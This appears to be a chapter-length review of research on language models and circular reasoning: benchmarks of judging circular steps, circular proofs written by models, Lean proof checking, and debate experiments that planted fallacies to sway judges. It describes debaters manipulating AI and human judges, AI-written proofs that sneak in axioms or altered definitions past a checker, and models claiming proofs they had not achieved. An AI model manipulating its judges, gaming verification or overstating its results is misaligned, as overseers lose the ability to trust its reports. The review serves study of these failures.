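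### Too many contradictions

On average, the models answered INCONSISTENT 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular problems than for the same problems with the cycle cut. The difference was 36.4 points for the constraint versions and 37.1 for the copies matched on probability. The table shows how often each model gave this wrong answer and how often it solved the circular problems.

| Model | INCONSISTENT: circular | INCONSISTENT: cycle cut | INCONSISTENT: constraints | Circular problems solved |
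|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% |

The effect was largest in Gemma and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The smaller Llama often reported contradictions even after Bae cut the cycle, and the difference between its first two figures could be due to chance. Qwen made the mistake least often and was by far the most accurate.

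The wording did not explain the results. Half of the circular and cycle-cut problems described registers that were on or off instead of statements that were true or false, and the difference was about the same with either wording. Every model also assigned the circular problems a higher probability per word than the versions with the cycle cut. This is better evidence against the explanation that the circular text was unusual than the 37.1-point result, which is not really a separate finding because the closest copy in 159 of 171 matches was the ordinary cycle-cut version. Bae also found few matches for Qwen, so the 37.1-point average relies mostly on the three models that made the mistake more often.

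The constraint result also needs some caution, because removing the talk of truth made models less likely to report a contradiction whether or not there was one. Models solved only 18% of the constraint versions, and when they were wrong they usually answered UNDERDETERMINED. Bae also tested 36 circular systems that had no solution. Models correctly called 64% of these inconsistent, but only 16% when the same conditions appeared as constraints. Bae suggests translating rules that refer to one another, such as company policies or legal provisions, into constraints and giving these to a separate logic program instead of relying on the model.

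The models also told the two cases apart poorly. They answered INCONSISTENT for 64% of the systems with a real contradiction and for 43% of all the circular systems that had a solution, a difference of only about 21 points.

Bae first noticed the effect in a small pilot, where models answered INCONSISTENT in 10 of 16 responses to circular problems and in 3 of 16 after the cycle was cut. The main study used new problems, and Bae fixed the hypotheses and statistics before collecting any responses. Individual answers were unstable. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 produced the same answer. The changes went in both directions, and the difference between circular and cycle-cut problems was slightly larger in the rerun (30.5 points) than in the original run (27.3 points).

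### What seems to trigger the mistake

Bae's explanation is that models try something like working from known truth values to unknown ones, and report a contradiction when they can't determine a value this way. The philosopher Saul Kripke called a sentence grounded if its truth value can be determined in this way. This differs from the sense used for arguments so far, which concerns whether a claim rests on something both sides accept. A sentence can be grounded in Kripke's sense even if it refers to itself. For example, "This sentence is true or two plus two is four" is true because its second half is true, whatever we say about the first.

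To test whether self-reference alone causes the mistake, Bae wrote 64 items in ordinary English. Ungrounded self-referential sentences drew 23.4 points more INCONSISTENT answers than grounded ones with the same correct answer. This fits the explanation, but most of the difference came from items such as "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." That sentence is false, because if it were true it would also have to be false, while calling it false creates no contradiction. A model might still answer INCONSISTENT because the sentence contradicts itself, which is a different mistake from failing to resolve a circular reference.

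The difference was 37.5 points on items whose correct answer was FALSE. On items whose correct answer was TRUE, it was 9.4 points, all of it from the smaller Llama. Three of the models also called most of the grounded false items inconsistent. The experiment in ordinary English is therefore much weaker evidence than the main one, and Bae treats it only as support.

None of Bae's 56 circular problems can be solved by working from known values, but in 15 of them, repeated guessing and revising settles on an answer whatever the first guess. Models called these 15 inconsistent slightly less often than the others, but three of the four models still called them inconsistent far more often than when the cycle was cut. Whether there is a known value to start from seems to matter most.

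Measurements of the models' internal activity only partly fit this picture. Bae used correct and incorrect simple sums to identify a pattern of activity in each model that separates true statements from false ones. Bae then looked for this pattern at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. When the cycle was cut, the pattern distinguished problems whose answer was TRUE from those whose answer was FALSE with a score of 0.69 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For circular problems, the score was 0.44 to 0.51.

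It was also close to chance for the constraint versions, at 0.52 to 0.60, yet these drew few INCONSISTENT answers, so not yet having the answer is not enough to make a model report a contradiction. Bae concludes that the mistake is most common when a model lacks the answer and the statements are also about one another's truth. Two other predictions failed. Circular problems did not make the models revise their internal states more in their later layers or spread their attention more widely. The measurements are only correlations, and a model could represent the answer in a form that this method would miss.

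### The opposite of being fooled

A judge fooled by a circular argument believes a claim because of support that isn't there. Bae's models made the opposite mistake by rejecting harmless circles. A judge with this habit might be hard to persuade with the footbridge argument, but it might also reject the economist's harmless account of the recession.

It is unclear whether the habit would carry over to arguments. Bae tested whether the truth of one statement depends on the truth of another, whereas judging an argument means deciding whether one claim supports another. Support can fall short of proof. For example, an engineer's skill makes her report more likely to be right but doesn't guarantee that it is. Bae's statements also came without reasons or an opponent.

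The footbridge argument also has a different logical structure from the three-speaker example. If we rewrite it as statements about truth, A becomes "B is true", B becomes "C is true", and C becomes "A is true". The three statements can all be true or all be false, so the right answer about A is UNDERDETERMINED, and a model that was fooled would answer TRUE. Bae's collection includes 36 circular systems whose correct answer is UNDERDETERMINED, but the main results show how often models answered INCONSISTENT, not how often they answered TRUE. The closest evidence comes from the items in ordinary English, where Qwen answered UNDERDETERMINED for every sentence that merely asserted its own truth. A judge should treat a claim supported only by itself the same way, but this result covers only one model and very simple sentences.

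Bae ran the study in October 2026 on four open models with between about 8 and 70 billion parameters, none of which was then among the strongest available. The most accurate of the four had one of the two smallest effects, so better models may make the mistake less often. Bae notes that closed models and those trained specifically for reasoning may behave differently.

### Judging a single step

Other studies have tested whether models accept faulty reasoning steps. In an early one, *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether models could find their own mistakes. They collected ten faulty and ten correct steps for each of 232 named fallacies and asked models whether each step was correct. GPT-4 did best, with 87.7% accuracy.

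The 232 fallacies included circular reasoning and begging the question, but Hong and colleagues reported results only for larger groups. Both belonged to a group of 54 fallacies on which GPT-4 scored 85.2%. If a model had accepted every circular step in those two categories but judged the correct steps properly, its score for the group would have fallen by less than two points. The question was also ambiguous for circular steps, because a bare restatement is valid and a model could defensibly call it correct.

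*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether process reward models can detect circular steps, among other errors. These models score each step of a solution, not just the final answer, and developers use the scores to train other models and to choose between candidate solutions. The researchers had GPT-4o insert various kinds of error into correct solutions to mathematics problems, and the models then had to identify the bad steps. In 758 of the solutions, the inserted error was what Song and colleagues call circular logic.

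Song and colleagues define circular logic as reasoning that returns to an earlier step before carrying on. If the correct solution goes from A to B, the altered one goes from A to C, back to A, and then to B. For example, someone might start with 2x = 6, add 4 to both sides to get 2x + 4 = 10, subtract 4 to return to 2x = 6, and then conclude that x = 3. Every line is true and the answer is right. This is a detour and not a circular argument, because the conclusion does not depend on it. They accordingly count circular logic as a kind of redundancy.

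The score in the table below runs up to 100 and gives equal weight to how well a model identifies bad steps and how well it identifies good ones. Song and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing. The other two columns show the share of bad steps each model caught and the share of good steps it accepted, both in solutions from the circular-logic category.

| Judge | Score | Bad steps caught | Good steps accepted |
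|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 63.8 | 44% | 83% |
| o1-mini | 63.7 | 47% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 66% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.8 | 23% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 48.1 | 7% | 98% |

The first four models have almost the same score but make quite different errors. GPT-4o caught two-thirds of the bad steps but also rejected a third of the good ones, while Gemini missed more than half of the bad steps but rejected far fewer good ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which its developers trained to score steps, missed more than three-quarters of the bad steps.

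People scored 81.7 in this category, well above every model. However, Song and colleagues drew only 50 solutions from each of the nine categories and divided the categories among three volunteers, so the human score seems to come from one person's judgements of 50 solutions. They also tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 of the 6,216 items in the whole collection.

Models caught false statements more often. The same Qwen model caught 51% of the bad steps in solutions where GPT-4o had inserted something that contradicted established facts. One likely reason is that a detour can consist entirely of true statements. Song and colleagues also note that training data for these models often labels redundant steps as neutral instead of incorrect, and they suggest using fewer neutral examples. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect how developers trained the models rather than an inability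 to notice circular reasoning.

### Why the two tests disagree

In Bae's study, models rejected harmless circles, while in the mathematics test most of them accepted many circular steps. The tasks differ enough to explain this. Bae asked about a whole system of statements and offered INCONSISTENT as an answer, which may have encouraged models to look for a contradiction. The mathematics test asked about one step at a time, and a circular step usually follows from the step before it, so a judge can detect the circularity only by comparing the step with something several lines earlier.

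A model that checks a debate step by step could miss the loop in the footbridge argument for the same reason. Asking it whether the whole argument contains a contradiction would not help either, since a circular argument need not contain one. It would be better to ask what supports each claim and whether any of that support comes from outside the loop, but none of these tests included that question.

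### Newer tests

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that further training on about 12,000 paired examples, in successive rounds, raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's circular-logic score from 55.0 to 60.2. Its overall score rose less, from 65.5 to 67.2. The trained model still scored below the best general-purpose models from the original test.

The medical test *MedPRMBench* is closer to arguments about the real world than the mathematics test is. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert errors into the reasoning behind 6,500 medical answers, and 86 physicians helped to check the results. Circular arguments were one of 14 kinds of error. Judges had to label every step as correct or incorrect, and were scored in the same way as on the mathematics test.

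| Judge | Score on chains containing a circular argument | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| Average of six open reasoning models | 54.4 | 53.8 |

The best models scored higher here than any model did on circular logic in the mathematics test, but the subjects and the inserted errors differ, so the comparison does not show how much models have improved. The scores in the first column also cover every kind of error in a chain of reasoning, not just circular arguments. A chain could contain up to three kinds, and on average about 3 of its 10 steps were wrong. A model could therefore score well by spotting an invented test result while accepting a circular argument, which may be why the two columns are so similar.

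Zheng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,870 further questions of the same kind. It scored 88.1 on the chains containing a circular argument, well above GPT-5.4. Across the whole test, it caught 76% of the bad steps and accepted 95% of the good ones. The open model QwQ-32B caught 86% of the bad steps, but it rejected most steps, good or bad, and accepted only 16% of the good ones. The small model's result suggests that training can make a judge stricter about bad reasoning without making it reject good reasoning. But the same process produced the errors in both the training questions and the test, so the model may partly have learned what those errors look like. A debater trying to hide a circular argument would have good reason to make it look different.

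## Question-begging reasoning written by language models

Researchers wrote or inserted almost all the circular steps in the tests above. A debate judge sees what the debaters write, so it also matters how often language models use circular arguments without being told to. Small models from 2023 often did so in short arguments. Circular reasoning seems to be one of the rarer mistakes in models' mathematical proofs, and newer models write far fewer faulty proofs.

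### Short arguments

Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, asked models to write a short argument for or against each of 100 topics. In a second round, they also told the models to avoid logical fallacies, and gave a definition and two examples. GPT-4 then labelled any fallacies in the arguments. The table shows how many of the 100 arguments it labelled circular.

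| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt warning about fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 29 | 5 |
| Mistral (7B) | 21 | 2 |
| Llama-2 with retrieved background text | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 3 | 0 |

With the plain prompt, circular arguments made up more than half of the fallacies from Llama-2 and Mistral. Llama-2's circular arguments fell from 29 to 12 when retrieval supplied it with relevant passages. This suggests that a model may restate its position partly because it has no evidence to offer.

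Further training on example arguments made circular arguments rare in the two smaller models. At most 1.5% of their arguments on similar topics were then circular, whichever training method the researchers used. On unfamiliar topics, the figure for Llama-2 was at most 4%. Other fallacies remained common, especially hasty generalisations.

These counts depend on GPT-4's labels. When Mouchel and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a label, the majority did 95.5% of the time. But when three people had to classify each argument themselves, choosing from 13 types of fallacy or none, at least two agreed on only 47% of the arguments. People may have accepted a plausible label that they would not have chosen. This can't easily explain a gap as large as 29 to 3, but the exact figures are rough.

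### A circular proof, step by step

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, gave ten models 200 proof problems at school and undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and sorted the mistakes into ten named types. Most mistakes were invalid steps, hidden assumptions, vague arguments or incomplete proofs, and circular reasoning was among the less common types.

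One of the circular proofs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The task was to prove that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so that AB + BC > AC. In condensed form, the proof runs:

1. A, B and C are the corners of a triangle.
2. **The straight segment AC is the shortest path from A to C. (This is the circular step.)**
3. The path from A to C through B has length AB + BC.
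4. B does not lie on AC, so the path through B is a detour and must be longer.
5. Therefore AB + BC > AC.

The model called step 2 a fundamental axiom of geometry. But as Guo and colleagues note, most formal systems prove the triangle inequality from more basic axioms, and the claim about shortest paths often follows from it. This is dependency circularity, because the premise is broader than the conclusion but normally depends on it. A teacher who let pupils assume that a straight line is the shortest path between two points could accept the proof.

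Their other example is less clearly circular. It concerns a sequence of numbers that starts at 1 and changes by a fixed amount, d, at each step. The model had to prove that a second sequence of a certain kind exists if d is a rational number. It took d to be positive, citing an earlier part of its proof in which it had assumed that the second sequence exists. That reasoning relies on the conclusion, but the problem also states that 1 is the smallest number in the two sequences combined, which rules out a negative d. Because the premise has this independent support, the argument is not circular under the definition used here. As in Sanford's university club example, the arguer gave a bad reason for a premise when a good one was available.

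People checked only whether whole proofs were right or wrong, not what types of mistake they contained. Even those verdicts varied with the judge. OpenAI's o1 passed 14% of the problems when Gemini was the judge and 38% when Doubao-1.6 was. The share of mistakes that a judge model labels circular probably varies at least as much.

### What expert graders found

For *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven people with olympiad medals or relevant doctoral training assess language models' solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The graders sorted the faults into six types, including begging the question. Inventing false facts was the most common fault in four of the five models. Begging the question was more common in geometry than in other subjects, perhaps because geometry problems depend more on chains of statements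 and less on algebra.

In one of their examples, the task is to prove that a polynomial P that stays the same under three substitutions can be written as a polynomial in a particular expression, t. The model correctly showed that t also stays the same under the substitutions, then concluded that P must depend only on t. This is what it had to prove, and it does not follow just because both stay the same. For example, x² and x⁴ both stay the same when −x replaces x, but x² is not a polynomial in x⁴.

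The graders called this begging the question because the last step works only if one already accepts the result. Another grader might have called it an unjustified leap. Many invalid arguments become circular if the conclusion is used as the missing premise, so the number of proofs counted as circular depends on how willing graders are to fill in missing premises.

Error counts also depend on how graders record mistakes. The annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) do not have to record anything after the first fatal error, and *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of proofs for the USA olympiad, also reports the first failure in each solution. A circular step that came after another serious mistake may therefore not be counted.

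The overall failure rate sets an upper limit on the share of proofs with a serious circular step, since a proof that experts accept as complete should not contain one. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade proofs for 272 university-level problems, using criteria that penalised circular reasoning and other hidden fallacies. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

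| Study | Problems | Model | Proofs with a significant fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues, April 2025 | Olympiad shortlists | o3-mini | 97% |
| | | DeepSeek-R1 | 96% |
| Guo and colleagues, June 2025 | School and undergraduate | DeepSeek-R1, January version | 86% |
| | | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 63% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June preview | 41% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, February 2026 | University | GPT-5 Pro | 23% |
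| | | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 14% |

At most about 14% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs could have failed because of circular reasoning, and the true share is probably much lower. The problems and graders differ between studies, so the clearest evidence of progress is the fall from 86% to 63% between two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems. Leading models now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so the early failure rates no longer apply.

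### Assumptions that sound like background knowledge

On harder problems, a model can assume what it needs to prove by making a claim that sounds like common knowledge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in answer to three questions from mathematicians' own research. All eight relied on an important claim that the model did not support.

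In one problem, the model had to determine whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent. They are not. The model started from a closely related false equivalence, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there. This begs the question, just as the word "murder" does in the argument against capital punishment.

Not all the unsupported claims begged the question. Some proofs mistakenly applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold. The eight proofs are also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose questions on which stronger models had already failed in similar ways.

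A confident tone doesn't help readers tell question-begging proofs from sound ones. In *Proof or Bluff?*, the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually knew when they had failed. One model, o3-mini, often called essential steps "trivial" and skipped them.

### Repetition in reasoning traces

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and sometimes the trace starts repeating itself. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 problems likely to cause this, including long divisions, route planning and logical paradoxes. Some models repeated strings of digits, while others, mostly those trained to reason at length, repeated whole statements.

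A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 repeated statements on 45% of the problems, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 0.3% with extended reasoning. The small DeepSeek model repeated statements on only 6% of a broad set of difficult exam questions.

Duan and colleagues call this circular reasoning because the generated text acts as a premise for its own recurrence. This is a loose use of "premise", since a sentence can make its own repetition more likely without being a reason to believe anything. For example, a trace that reads "the bridge is safe; wait, let me check; the bridge is safe" repeats a claim but does not use it as support.

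One finding comes closer to circular support. Before a model began to repeat itself word for word, it often wrote differently worded sentences while its internal activity kept returning to the same few clusters. This suggests that the content was already repeating, but similar activity does not show that one sentence was meant to support another.

The loops also usually began when a model could not find a solution and kept retrying, so they are poor evidence that repetition leads models to accept an answer. To test for that, researchers could delete the repeated passages from a trace that reaches an answer and see whether the model still gives the same answer with the same confidence. They would also have to check whether the remaining text contained a sound argument, in which case the repetition was harmless padding.

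### What a proof checker rules out

In mathematics, software can rule out one kind of circular argument. A person or model writes a proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks it. The kernel either accepts or rejects the proof, whereas the feedback available for informal reasoning is vague, according to course notes from MIT. According to Lean's reference manual, an accepted theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in any files it imports.

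A proof can cite only theorems that Lean has already accepted. Suppose someone enters the footbridge argument as three lemmas, or intermediate results, and tries to prove each from the next and the last from the first. Lean rejects the first lemma because its proof cites one that has not been accepted yet. Reordering them does not help, since every lemma in the loop depends on another. Lean does let a proof refer to the theorem it is proving, but only for a smaller case. The proof for the number 5 may use the result for 4, as long as the chain ends at a case with its own proof.

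An author can still assume the conclusion in the theorem's statement. Lean accepts "if the bridge is safe, then the bridge is safe" because it is valid, but a careless reader might think Lean has proved the bridge safe. An example from the Lean community (2022) assumes that 1 = 2 and proves that 3 = 4. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but it lists none here because the false assumption is part of the theorem's statement. If the author instead enters 1 = 2 as a lemma and leaves out its proof, the list shows that a proof is missing.

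An argument can also assume its conclusion through its definitions. If "safe" means "approved by the engineer", her approval proves that the bridge is safe, but the theorem no longer means what most readers would think. Members of the Lean community have raised the concern that new definitions in AI-written proofs might change what the target theorem means. An author could also declare the conclusion as an axiom. The company Axiom Math offers a tool that guards against both problems by comparing a proof with a trusted version of the statement and its definitions, and by flagging forbidden axioms and unproved lemmas.

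Somebody still has to confirm that the trusted version means what people think it means, and Lean's manual makes this a condition of relying on the check. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the right way to validate a proof depends on whether its author is you, someone you trust or someone trying to trick you. A judge should treat a debater assigned to defend a false answer as someone trying to trick them.

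Most debates are about claims that no proof checker can settle. A debater could put the case for the footbridge into Lean, but would have to enter the engineer's reliability as an assumption. That would at least make the unsupported premise visible. But Lean could not check whether the premise was true, and the proof would treat her report as conclusive when it is only evidence. Translating the argument into code could also hide a restatement if someone entered two wordings of one claim as separate claims, as happened in Walton's argument diagram.

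## Experiments that plant a fallacy in one side's case

For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University staged debates about small mysteries. A proof checker can't settle such questions, so the outcome of each debate depends on the judge. The researchers rewrote one side's case to see whether misleading arguments won votes. In some debates they made that side commit one of seven logical fallacies, including begging the question. Their study comes closer than any of the experiments so far to planting a circular argument in a debate and recording the verdict.

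### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The debates are about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy, and each story has a known culprit. One language model accuses the culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect. Each speaks three times, first to recount facts that suit its side, then to make its accusation, and then to answer the other model.

For each story, Liu and colleagues generated one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones. They used four kinds of manipulation and applied each kind to each side in two variants. The manipulated debater committed fallacies, kept returning to a fact from its opening speech (anchoring), used needless technical language, or argued at greater length. Each of the 369 people in the final sample read one debate without seeing the original story. They earned an extra 50 cents for picking the side that accused the real culprit.

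A manipulation changed only one side's accusation and rebuttal. The other side's speeches stayed the same word for word, so that side could not point out the fallacy in its rebuttal. An opponent in an ordinary debate would have the chance and a good reason to do so. The experiment therefore tested how judges respond to a fallacy that nobody challenges.

### How far the verdicts moved

When the researchers manipulated the first speaker's case, 66.9% of readers sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when they manipulated the second speaker's case. The average shift towards the manipulated side is half of this gap, or 8.6 percentage points.

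| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Longer argument | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically reliable. The interval for fallacies runs from a small penalty to a gain of 18 points. A perfect judge would have shown no shift in response to the fallacy, because it gave no information about who was guilty. It left the facts in the speech unchanged, and the researchers added it to true and false accusations equally often.

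Longer arguments are different, because the researchers lengthened a speech by adding a second reason and the facts behind it. Readers may have seen some of those facts in the opening speeches, but the ordinary version of the speech did not use them to support its case. So some of the 11-point shift may be a sensible response to the extra reason. The other three manipulations average about 8 points, so the combined result probably does not depend on this one.

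In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of readers sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the researchers manipulated that speaker's case. Compared with the ordinary debates, manipulation helped the second speaker by 21 points and did not help the first. But only 72 people read an ordinary debate, so the 70.8% figure could easily be 10 points too high. The experiment shows fairly well that it matters which side's case is manipulated, but it doesn't show that manipulation helps both sides.

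Readers picked the culprit only about 51% of the time, with or without a manipulation. They were right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%), and Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But each story kept the same order throughout, and the side accusing the culprit went first in two of the four, so those two stories may have produced easier debates.

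### How much of this was circular

The instructions for begging the question tell the debater to assume the disputed point in a premise and word it to sound self-evident. The first of their two examples, a case of equivalence circularity, is that a rule is fair because it treats everyone in the fairest possible way. In the second, a prosecutor argues that a defendant's dishonest explanation proves he meant to mislead the police, then repeats the reason in a different order. Anyone who doubts that he meant to mislead them will also doubt that the explanation was dishonest, so calling it dishonest assumes what the prosecutor has to prove.

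Each example is only a sentence or two long, unlike the footbridge argument, whose loop passes through several different claims. The experiments on counting recycled support suggest that short repetitions are easier to notice, so readers who spotted the circularity in these examples might still miss it in a longer argument.

The speeches also contained real evidence, because the debaters still had to state their assigned facts. For example, the side accusing Colonel Barrow of taking the necklace can mention his suit's large pockets. An ordinary speech might say that he could have hidden a necklace in them, while a question-begging speech might say that the pockets in which he hid the necklace show that he took it. A reader of the question-begging speech still learns about the pockets and can supply the missing reasoning. A vote against the colonel would then show only that the reader found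 the pockets suspicious.

The published inventory labels 16 debates as containing a fallacy without identifying which fallacy each contains, so it does not show how often begging the question appears, if at all. The seven fallacies cannot all appear equally often, because 16 is not divisible by seven.

Even if the fallacies were spread evenly across the debates, each would have only about 11 readers. The plan gave each of the 16 debates five readers, or 80 in all, and 76 remained after the researchers excluded people who had read too fast or failed a check. With about 11 readers per fallacy, the margin of error would be nearly 30 points in each direction. If begging the question moved verdicts by 7 points, an experimenter would need about 360 readers of question-begging debates to have an 80% chance of detecting it, almost as many people as read all the debates in this study.

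The 7.1-point figure is therefore weak evidence about fallacies in general and almost no evidence about circular arguments. Readers might have rejected the circular speeches and been persuaded by the false dilemmas, or the reverse.

### Debates chosen for their effect

Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each manipulated debate before any person read it. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the manipulated side, compared with its verdict on the ordinary version, and no model's verdict moved the other way. They regenerated each debate that failed this test until it passed.

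This screening makes sense for finding out whether effective manipulations exist. It is less useful for estimating how well judges resist a typical fallacy, because the researchers discarded attempts that had no effect on any model. If most circular speeches failed in this way, readers could not tell from the final results.

In the published verdicts on the surviving fallacy debates, there were 48 cases where a model could have switched to the manipulated side because it had picked the other side in the ordinary version. The models switched in 23 of them. Each model had eight opportunities to switch, and the table shows that the results differed greatly between models.

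| Model | Switches to the side using a fallacy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 8 |

GPT-5.4 identified the culprit in all four ordinary debates, so each of its six switches was from the culprit to an innocent suspect. However, in four of those six debates it was the only model that switched, and the debates would have been dropped if it hadn't. Because a model's verdict can vary from one run to the next, keeping only debates where some verdict changed in the direction required for selection would keep chance changes along with real ones.

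The human results avoid this second problem because the readers had no part in choosing the debates. The results show that some of the debates that sway models can also sway people, but they still apply only to debates chosen for their effect.

Another model rated the quality of each debate, and both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30. The rating had six headings worth five points each, and only one of them covered logic. A side whose speech contained a fallacy could therefore score 2 for argumentation and still pass with full marks on the other headings, such as clarity, organisation and politeness.

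### Few readers could say what was wrong

After giving their verdicts, readers answered questions about biased debating. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 30% correctly named the manipulated side and 11% also identified the kind of manipulation. When the manipulation was a fallacy, the figures were 24% and 8%.

Many readers who reported bias may have been guessing. In the ordinary debates, which contained no manipulation, 49% of readers said they had noticed some, compared with 54% in the fallacy debates. Readers who suspect bias in about half of debates will sometimes name the right side by luck.

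However, the questionnaire's wording may explain the low figure for identifying fallacies. It never used the word "fallacy", and the correct option described a debater who repeatedly uses "one selected reasoning shortcut". Someone who had noticed that a speech assumed its own conclusion might not have realised that this option described the problem. A better test would ask readers to mark the sentence they thought was faulty and explain why.

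Readers who named the manipulated side had voted for it less often than other readers (48% against 63%). Noticing the manipulation may have helped them discount it, but they were asked to name the side only after giving their verdict, and readers who had just rejected a debater might have been more inclined to call that debater biased. In Holyoak and Simon's lawsuit experiments, people's opinions of the arguments similarly shifted toward their verdicts.

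Readers wrote their explanations before anyone mentioned bias, so the explanations avoid some of this difficulty. Nineteen readers of manipulated debates pointed to a flaw in someone's reasoning, and nine of them (47%) sided with the manipulated debater. Among readers who mentioned neither a flaw nor a bias, 64% sided with that debater. The difference is in the expected direction, but the group of 19 is very small, and some of them may have been criticising the other side.

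Naming the manipulated side did not make readers more accurate. They picked the culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for everyone else. The manipulated side was right in half of the debates, so judges who turn against every debater who commits a fallacy will reject some true accusations. In the terms used earlier, such judges notice the fault but discount too much, so their verdicts are no more accurate.

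People who said they were familiar with the particular manipulation in their debate were also just as likely as others to side with the argument that used it. Familiarity was self-reported, though, and may reflect confidence more than skill.

### Earlier tests with language models

The name of the fallacy condition, "fallacy oversight", comes from research on language models that grade answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists it among the biases of such models, along with a preference for longer answers and for answers that cite authorities. The paper credits, among other work, a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues of how human and model judges overlook errors planted in an answer. Grading a finished answer is simpler than judging a debate, where two sides dispute what counts as an error.

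In an earlier study, *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 try to persuade a second model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, of 200 claims on controversial topics, such as whether it should be illegal to declaw a cat. The second model replied for up to ten rounds. In one version, a helper model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies.

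GPT-3.5 ended up accepting 37% of the claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29% when it did not. GPT-4 ended up accepting 67% and 37%, respectively. The abstract states that fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, which does not follow from these percentages. A helper that improved the arguments without adding fallacies was much less effective on GPT-4, so the advantage did not come just from having a second model rewrite the messages.

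This study provides little evidence about circular arguments. The helper's instructions name nine tactics, including "false information" but not circular reasoning. GPT-4 may therefore often have been persuaded by an invented fact, which would be a different weakness from accepting bad logic. The topics also have no agreed answer, so changing one's mind on a question such as declawing cats is not necessarily a mistake.

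### A test that scores circular arguments separately

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, make the same objection to controversial topics and use factual questions instead. A model first has to answer a question correctly, for example by naming oxygen as the most abundant element in the earth's crust. It then has to keep its answer when someone says, without argument, that it is wrong. If it does, it is given up to three arguments for the false claim, all using the same fallacy, and answers again after each one. A model that changes its answer to "don't know" still counts as having resisted.

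Circular reasoning is one of the ten fallacies in the test and has its own score. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model avoided the false answer throughout, averaged over four sets of questions. Some of these averages differ slightly from those in the paper's summary, which contains a few arithmetic errors.

| Model | Circular arguments | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 89% |
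| Llama-3.1-405B | 93% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 66% |

All six models resisted circular arguments better than they resisted the average fallacy. The contrast was greatest for Llama-3.1-405B, which gave way to only 7% of circular arguments but to about 70% of those that used a word in two senses. Within the Llama family, larger models also did better than smaller ones. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

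Much of this success may be due to how obvious the arguments were. In the published example, the persuader says that silicon is abundant because studies report it, and that studies report it because silicon is abundant. It then announces that "this circular logic is flawless" and later admits that its argument is circular, which no debater trying to win would do. The selection method favored such examples because an argument could enter the collection only if a model correctly named its fallacy, which would tend to exclude arguments whose circularity was well hidden.

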